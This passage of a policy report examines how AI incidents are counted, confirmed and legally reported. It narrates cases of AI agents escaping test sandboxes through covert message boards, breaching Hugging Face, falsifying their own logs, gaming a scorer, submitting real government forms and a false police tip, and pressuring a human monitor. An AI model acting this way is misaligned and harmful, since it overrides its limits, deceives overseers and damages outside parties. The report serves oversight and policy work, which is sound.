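Even counting the events is difficult. The software had merged five posts about the coding platform Replit into one incident, and the researchers split them into five after a review. By their own description, two of the five were later reports of events that other posts in the group had already covered. One of those events appears to be the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few duplicates hardly affect a total of 698, but they show that the date of a post may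 not indicate when the event happened.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found many incidents that the usual catalogs lacked, and they report that the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of them. In the most widely discussed incident, with 112 posts, an agent deleted emails while its user, a director at Meta, was telling it to stop. This happened in February 2026, and the AI Incident Database added it between May and July.

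The Loss of Control Observatory, which continues this work, counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to the summary in the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). June's count must therefore have been around half of the 319 from February and March. Either incidents became rarer in the spring or the observatory changed how it counts them, so the figures for the two periods don't show a steady rise. The OECD's monitor lists all of July's incidents as a single entry.

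### Treating incidents like an epidemic

Health agencies often have to respond to an epidemic while their case counts are late and incomplete. Abraham and colleagues adapted the agencies' methods to AI. They sort each type of harm into one of six phases: no recorded cases yet, rare cases, rapid spread, a steady level without effective safeguards, a steady level with effective safeguards, and rare cases because the safeguards work.

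To choose a phase, they begin with records from the AI Incident Database and estimate when the events happened, since reports often come much later. They then divide the counts by a measure of exposure, where they have one, and check whether bursts of media attention could have distorted the counts. Finally, they use statistical models to look for points where the level of risk changed.

The researchers tested the approach on automated cars, using California's collision reports as the benchmark. Monthly counts from the AI Incident Database and the California reports were barely correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. When the researchers assigned phases from each source separately, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California received at least one collision report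 every month.

This comparison may be slightly unfair, because the database's series seems to include Teslas with a human driver in charge and cars outside California, neither of which the state's reports cover. Still, the match is so weak that a regulator couldn't have used the news-based record to tell whether automated cars were becoming more dangerous. When Abraham and colleagues divided the database's incidents by the miles driven in California, the rate appeared to fall between December 2020 and November 2024, but the decline could have been due to chance (p = 0.27).

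The researchers conclude that experts have to interpret the data. To demonstrate this, they used only the incident reports and their knowledge of the industry to identify three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022, and Cruise's exit after the San Francisco crash in October 2023. Their reading is sensible, but it is a weak test because they did the interpreting themselves and already knew what had happened.

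No official count of deepfakes exists for comparison. Abraham and colleagues used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, and measured exposure by the number of "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub gave eight deepfake tools. After these corrections, the risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, although the raw counts didn't surge until 2023. The jump remained when the researchers varied their assumptions, but it could still be wrong, because stars show how much programmers like a tool, not how many deepfakes people make with it.

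All three studies find that news-based databases give a distorted picture, but the studies are not independent. Simon Mylius worked on all of them, and Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, worked on two. McGregor at least has no obvious motive to exaggerate the database's weaknesses.

### Blind spots for frontier AI

A binding list can still work when many cases are missing. CISA, for example, can list a software flaw on evidence of a single attempt to exploit it, even if it has missed many others. The gap is more serious when a kind of failure almost never reaches a database, because there may then be no case to confirm.

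Slow or private harms often don't reach a database. A chatbot's bad advice to a suicidal user normally stays private unless the user dies and the family reads the messages. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and company data to study harms like this, since better incident reporting would still miss most of them. Such data could show that a model has a problem even if no individual case becomes public.

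Language also limits what databases catch. The OECD's monitor draws on "reputable international news outlets", according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, so it can easily miss what only local media report. In 2026 Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, noticed reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election and searched the country's local coverage for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns that such a cluster partly reflects what the editors chose to research. Similar searches would probably find more incidents in at least some other countries, but nobody knows how many.

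Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer, where the developer can't see what it does. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should therefore cover the whole supply chain, not just the original developer. They cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Victims of a real attack like this would probably notice the damage but might never learn that AI was involved. The evidence of which model was used could be on a machine that only the attacker controls.

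Failures inside AI companies may be the most important gap, because developers test and use their newest models before anyone else can. An older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* listed only 2% of incidents as happening before a system's release. Less harm may well happen at that stage, but outsiders also have very little chance of seeing the harm that does occur.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation without enough safeguards to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. According to Matias and Zhang, developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed its own breaches on July 30 and said it had stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems. Companies can have reasons to keep quiet about such events, but some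 of these incidents may have gone unreported because the company that ran the test hadn't noticed what its model did.

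## What does it take to confirm that an AI system failed?

After someone notices an AI failure, the keeper of a binding list still has to confirm it. CISA can list a software flaw once it has reliable evidence that someone tried to exploit it. To list an AI failure, the keeper would have to establish up to five things, and different organisations often hold the evidence for them.

| What to show | Main evidence | Who usually holds it |
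|---|---|---|
| The event happened | Logs, deleted files, a submitted form | The affected party |
| An AI system did it | The agent's transcript, matched with the affected party's records | The operator |
| Which model and version | Records of which model handled each request | The developer or cloud provider |
| Nobody instructed it | The prompt and everything else the agent read | The operator |
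| It could happen again | Repeated trials with the same model, prompt and tools | Whoever can run that model |

In the invented clinic whose agent cancelled appointments, the appointment book would show that forty bookings had disappeared. The agent's transcript, a record of what it read, reasoned and did, would show whether the agent or a receptionist cancelled them. But the clinic might not know which version of the model was running that evening, and it couldn't try to reproduce the failure on real patients.

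Showing that nobody instructed the agent is especially hard, because an investigator has to rule out every source of an instruction. Any email or web page the agent read could have contained a planted command. NIST, NSA and CISA count an action as instructed if it results from such a command, or from a backdoor someone deliberately built into the model. The patients are no better off in those cases, but the clinic has a different problem to fix.

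### Why software flaws are easier to confirm

People can usually reproduce a software bug if they have the version number and the steps, but a language model can respond differently each time. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's data in one of every 1,000 runs. A tester who repeats the task 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the failure (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37), and needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A million runs by customers would produce about 1,000 deletions. A few trials without a failure are therefore weak evidence that a reported failure didn't happen.

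The trials also have to use the same model, but developers can update a model without changing its name. A tester who can't reproduce a failure a month later may be testing a different model.

The same model behaves differently when its instructions and tools change. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. OpenAI later used the same kind of test to measure how readily a model would compromise infrastructure. The model's tendency to do so could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A test in one setting can therefore miss a failure that is common in another.

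Outsiders often don't know what logs exist. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in test environments from which the company's models had reached real systems. Anthropic's first reply hadn't addressed that question. The letter also asked whether anyone had collected network logs in those environments and who was responsible for reviewing them.

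Finally, agents carry no identification that a victim can check. If an agent logs in with a password it found online, the victim's records will show a login by the password's owner. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI, recommends requiring more reliable attribution of agents' actions and specifying what data developers must preserve.

### What the logs need to contain

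An agent's failure can build up over many steps, so its last action rarely explains what went wrong. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts, recommends recording the whole sequence. This includes the messages the agent exchanged, the tools it used and their versions, its permissions, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and any work it passed to other agents. Memory records matter because an attacker can plant a note in memory that the agent acts on much later.

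The EU AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, from December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, and companies will have to keep the logs for at least six months. But the Act doesn't specify log fields for tool use, memory or delegation. The paper also warns that six months may be too short if someone corrupted an agent's memory gradually.

The records a company should keep also depend on their purpose. An engineer who wants to reproduce a failure needs the agent's exact configuration and inputs, while a court may want proof that nobody altered the records. Detailed logs can contain personal data and trade secrets, so keeping everything also creates risks.

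In voluntary guidance, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse root causes, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Logs now have to resist tampering by AI agents as well as human intruders, because in the Hugging Face case the agents tried to falsify their own records.

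### How the breach of Hugging Face came to light

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments designed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and 13.

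OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and blocked the weaknesses it had found. The tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

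Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI to sort through security alerts, and then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Its public notice of July 16, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company didn't know which model was behind it. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19 a new alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate its research systems. A day later, they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the breach. Its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI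 announced its role on July 21.

This match is the strongest evidence in the case. The two companies had collected their records separately, so a mistake by one of them couldn't easily explain the agreement.

### Who investigated the breach

OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. It also invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The two sides agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates to cover. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but it could not remove the terms themselves. METR says the report notes every important removal. METR took no payment, but it used about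 $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The researchers first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for any agent that used the main message board. To check for missing records, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, although many transcripts had small gaps.

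About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) first wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, but METR found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers. They mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI now accepts that most agents had the answers, but still lists looking up solutions online as a primary cause. The motive affects the fix, because hiding the solutions better wouldn't stop agents that want to deceive the scorer.

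The evidence had weaknesses. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, because agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The ones the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot. The researchers saw no agent succeed in changing or deleting messages on the board, but they couldn't rule it out, because agents had gained administrator access to the systems behind the board by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied it.

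The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that these agents made mistakes and might have misled the researchers without anyone noticing.

### What they settled and what they didn't

The companies and the outside researchers agree that OpenAI's agents carried out the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The main model was an unreleased research prototype with no official public name. OpenAI calls it "Internal Model 1" in its summary, while METR calls it "highly-persistent internal model", so a registry would have to assign its own identifier.

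There is also good evidence that nobody ordered the attack, since some agents reasoned that it was outside their task before joining in. But their task was to exploit software, and Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left the prompt out of its report. Without the prompt, readers of the report can't judge how clearly OpenAI had set the limits.

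It is less certain whether the failure could happen again. OpenAI sensibly deactivated and locked away the main model, but this prevented METR from running trials on it, which would have been the most direct way to test for a repeat. Before the breach, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents getting stuck on tasks that may be impossible is therefore an obvious condition to watch for.

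The hundredfold improvement with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out failures. If one run in 100 failed without them, 20,000 runs with them could still produce two failures. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests.

METR's agreement didn't cover how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. OpenAI has itself studied how training produced the behaviour, and is still reviewing its response to the early warnings.

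### Anthropic's visa forms and false police tip

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a milder group of failures in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had submitted forms on real websites, run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and worked around limits on data and web access.

In one case, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them.

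In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On the Philadelphia police's page for unsolved murders, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the tip ended up in spam and never reached the homicide investigators.

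| | Event | Developer made the connection | Affected party learned of the developer's role | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| Visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | No date given | Early October | October 9 |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Hugging Face had noticed its breach within days, but a false tip looks much like any other spam, and the police had no reason to connect the evidence in their own system with an AI company. Anthropic found the forms by reviewing transcripts. If it had deleted transcripts after three months, that review would probably have missed the visa form from May.

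It's easier to show that the visa forms were filed without instruction than that the tip was. The model that filed the forms had a practice copy to work on and went beyond it. In the task that led to the tip, Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Nobody asked for a false witness statement, but an agent that invents and performs tasks on random web pages will eventually fill in a form, so the instructions were part of the problem.

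NIST, NSA and CISA's definition of a control incident covers breaches of implicit limits, and lying to the police presumably breaches one. But the action must also be "significant", and people could reasonably disagree about whether a tip that went straight to spam meets that condition.

Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved and gave few details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The police and the State Department have commented publicly on their own cases, but in most of the others, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account, including its judgement that the real-world impact was minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

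### Who can confirm a failure

The developer can usually investigate most easily, because it already has the model and often the transcripts, but it also has the most to lose. When a company admits that its model sent the police a false tip, the admission is believable because it is embarrassing. There is more reason to doubt that the company's account is complete, that it explains the cause correctly, and that it conveys how serious the failure was. OpenAI had admitted responsibility, but its first account of the motive was incomplete, perhaps only because the company wrote it within days.

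An affected party has little reason to protect the developer, and it can use its own logs to confirm an event that the developer missed. But it sees only its own side of the event, and it may lack the means to investigate. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which a police department probably couldn't have done.

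Independent investigators can question the developer's explanation, as METR did, but METR depended on OpenAI for its access and data. METR also discloses that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate Anthropic's own earlier breaches. That is much better than six days, but no one could investigate each of the tens of thousands of incidents that companies were reportedly examining in September this thoroughly. GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations only for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

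A government evaluator can sometimes collect the evidence itself. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. One agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person monitoring it. If the institute ran the agents itself, it wouldn't have needed Anthropic's permission to read their logs. But in that case it was also reporting a failure of its own test, so it wasn't a neutral judge. A separate public investigator, like the NTSB in aviation, would be more neutral, but it would need the power to demand logs from whoever had them.

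### Grading the evidence

A catalog that required all five findings for every entry would exclude most known failures, but one that accepted any report would contain entries that companies could easily dispute. Kumar and colleagues avoid this choice by grading their records. They rate 457 as high-confidence and 30 as medium-confidence. They allow a medium grade when the original source is unavailable and a secondary report supports the event. These grades reflect the quality of the published sources. A binding list would also need to grade what investigators have established about the failure, and the scale below is only an illustration of how it could.

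| Level | What the evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reported | Someone describes a failure and provides a record, such as a screenshot | A typical post on X |
| 2. Event confirmed | The affected party's records show the event, and an AI system probably caused it | Hugging Face breach on July 16 |
| 3. Attributed | The operator's records match the event and identify the model and its instructions | False police tip |
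| 4. Independently checked | Investigators from outside the developer have examined the logs and agree on the main facts | Hugging Face breach on August 26 |

The Hugging Face breach would have risen two levels in six weeks. Incident 1828, in which agents tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website, would stay at the second level until someone verified which models were involved.

A catalog needs a separate field for how likely a failure is to recur, because even an independently checked event may be hard to reproduce. The field could list the number of trials, the number of failures and the setting, for example "3 failures in 5,000 runs with the customer's tools". For the main model in the Hugging Face breach, catalogers would have to record that no outsider had been able to run any trials.

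A developer could try to keep an entry at the second level by refusing to share its logs. The catalog's keeper could discourage this by publishing what it requested, when it asked, and whether the developer supplied it.

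## What must developers report by law, and who sees the reports?

The keeper of a catalog can ask developers about failures but can't require them to answer. The EU, California, New York and China have passed laws that require developers to report some failures, and members of Congress have proposed similar laws. The laws differ on which failures developers must report. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI notified the EU's AI regulator, but California officials concluded that their state's law didn't require a report.

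### Two duties in the EU

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". Both fall on the provider, the company that puts the system or model on the market. Both also depend on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

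- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

For high-risk systems, Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system probably played a part, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's rules for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so this duty will have little effect before then.

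Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them as two days for a disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harms. The developer then updates its report every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

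The first report must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the developer's response, and any advice to the authorities. A root cause analysis can follow later. Public databases usually lack information about the model and the cause, so these reports could contain much of what a binding list would need. Signatories must keep their records for at least five years, longer than the six months the Act requires for the logs of high-risk systems. Neither the Commission's guidance nor the US rule on drug reports treats a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

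The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the Office's first formal requests for information, which cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests because the Office found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

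### State laws built on one definition

California's SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
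- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

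The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. A report needs little more than the date, a short description, and the reason the incident qualifies. Cal OES keeps the reports confidential and must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. On its page about the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES also invites members of the public to report incidents through the same portal developers use.

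Fines can reach $1 million per violation, but only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must therefore report but faces no fine for failing to. Even for large companies, it is hard to tell whether the law works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

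New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the Act's reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. Matias and Zhang describe a new state agency, DIGIT, that will monitor incidents and enforce the law. They object that the Act's coverage depends on the money and computing power spent on training a model, from which a regulator can learn little about what an agent can do once someone connects it to tools.

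New York and Illinois (in SB 315) copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so all three states share any gaps in it.

### China's rules and the main regimes compared

China's reporting duties for generative AI mostly concern content. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes two sets of rules besides China's general rules on cybersecurity and data. Under Article 14 of the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content or misuse must promptly stop it, correct the problem and inform the authorities. The second set, which covers "deep synthesis" (including deepfakes), requires providers to remove illegal or harmful content, keep records and report to the Cyberspace Administration of China.

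Article 14 ties reporting a problem to fixing it more directly than the American laws do. The corrections it requires can include further training of the model, according to *AI incident reporting*, a review of such rules. But the article would apply poorly to an agent that broke into another company's servers without producing illegal content.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
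|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority | Reports generally confidential | Set by each country |
| EU, most capable models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Reports generally confidential | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Cal OES | Anonymised yearly summary | $1 million per violation |
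| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | DIGIT | Yearly report | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China, generative AI | Illegal content or misuse | "Promptly" | Government departments | Not specified | Suspension of the service |

Like the incident databases, the Western laws tend to miss slow harm spread over many people. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that California's definition refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding up related ones. Their example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which at its peak generated about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual deepfake images an hour. The harm from one such image may be moderate, but it becomes severe when there are millions.

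EU rules for banks and other financial firms show that a law can require firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause. A firm can judge how serious those failures are by measures such as whether they affected more than 10% of its users or lasted more than 24 hours. Under the AI laws, by contrast, a developer has to work out whether it has breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights, or whether more than 50 people have been killed or badly hurt. A cyberattack that caused lasting distress to 10,000 people could fall far short of California's thresholds.

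### The words that decided the Hugging Face case

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, and the damage was far less than $1 billion, so only the deception clause of California's definition could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) splits that clause into three conditions, all of which an incident must meet.

The model must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public evidence did not settle whether the agents had done this, because they might simply have tried every available way to finish their task. The evidence of deception became much stronger in August, when METR reported that agents had put false entries in their own records and had aimed to make their cheating look legitimate.

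The deception must also have happened "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This excludes only deception that a test was designed to elicit, so deception during other tests can still count. OpenAI's test was designed to find out whether agents could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack an outside company. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met.

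The hardest condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think that an incident with little financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But one could reasonably argue that the incident meets the condition. The law's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the breach was the kind of conduct the definition covers, though not on the same scale. The clause also requires only evidence of a higher risk, and hundreds of agents joining an attack that nobody ordered looks like such evidence.

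Cal OES disagreed. Jonathan Snow, its deputy director for homeland security, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings 16 days later. The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies, which is true but doesn't identify which condition the breach failed to meet.

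Arnold and Llerena's broader criticism seems right whatever one thinks of this case. To know whether it must report an incident, a developer first has to decide whether the incident involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe. Often nobody can answer those questions without an investigation, but the report is supposed to give the government the information it needs to start one.

In the EU, none of the four harms in Article 3(49) of the AI Act is a break-in as such, so the breach would have to qualify as, for example, serious harm to property, or an infringement of fundamental rights if it exposed personal data. The Code of Practice is much clearer, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks. But the Code is voluntary, and it is debatable whether it can add to the kinds of incident in the Act. Lawyers and commentators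 disagree about whether the breach was reportable. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future breaches may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training company's website, doubts that the Act required OpenAI's report.

The second uncertainty is whether an exemption applies. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before the provider puts it on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exempts incidents like these from the Act. The exemption fits the unreleased prototype that did most of the hacking better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, according to a Politico article quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).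 If the exemption covers the prototype but not Sol, OpenAI's duty to report the breach could depend on Sol's small part in it. The Code, however, applies throughout a model's life, including before its release.

OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it, sooner than any of these laws would have required, so slow disclosure wasn't the problem in either place.

OpenAI's later conduct suggests it reads the EU duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that the company filed no formal report about two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. In the other, independent researchers said its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't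 confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. The article's headline implies that OpenAI broke the rules, but according to its text, the Act is unclear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state's attorney general is investigating the breach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

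### Demands and guidance from Washington

No federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain that other laws cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. But if a developer finds alarming behaviour in a test, and no data leaks and nobody loses money, it may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

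In October 2026 the White House tried to change this without a new law. Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 that one of its models had submitted visa applications on the department's website. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, announced that every AI company must disclose and remedy security incidents involving its models. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to an Axios report cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The announcement didn't mention penalties or say how the requirement would be enforced. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the directive as the task force's first "action".

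The demand looks legally weak. Congress hadn't created such a duty, and nobody has defined what counts as an incident, when a report is due or what happens to a company that doesn't report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A company that depends on the government's goodwill or its contracts may well comply anyway.

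A week after the announcement, NIST, NSA and CISA published their expressly voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents. Three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. Within eight days, then, one part of the government had called notification mandatory and another had called it voluntary. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments in which developers test models. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so it covers the stage at which the Hugging Face breach happened. In November, NIST still listed the sharing of incident information as an area for future work.

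### Two bills in the House

Congress had not passed any of the main reporting bills by early December 2026. The two most relevant House bills take very different approaches.

H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would set up a voluntary programme at NIST, without requiring anyone to report or repair flaws. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), which Representative Ross proposed in June, would have NIST agree on common definitions with industry and researchers, develop ways to rank flaws by severity, and create a national database or adapt an existing one. NIST could let a university or research institution run the database. The bill defines a flaw in almost the same words as Longpre and colleagues do, so a flaw would count even if it had never hurt anyone. The database could give AI flaws the stable identifiers they now lack.

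Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would make reporting compulsory. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have seven days to report once they knew, or reasonably believed, that one of the following had happened:

- A model tried to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems.
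- Someone stole or nearly stole a model's weights, or the model tried to copy them out itself.
- A model showed that it could seriously help with cyberattacks or with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones.
- A model, without prompting, showed that it could greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security.
- One of these events was likely and would have posed a serious risk, but only luck or an outsider prevented it.

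The Secretary could add others. A company that failed to report could face a fine of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

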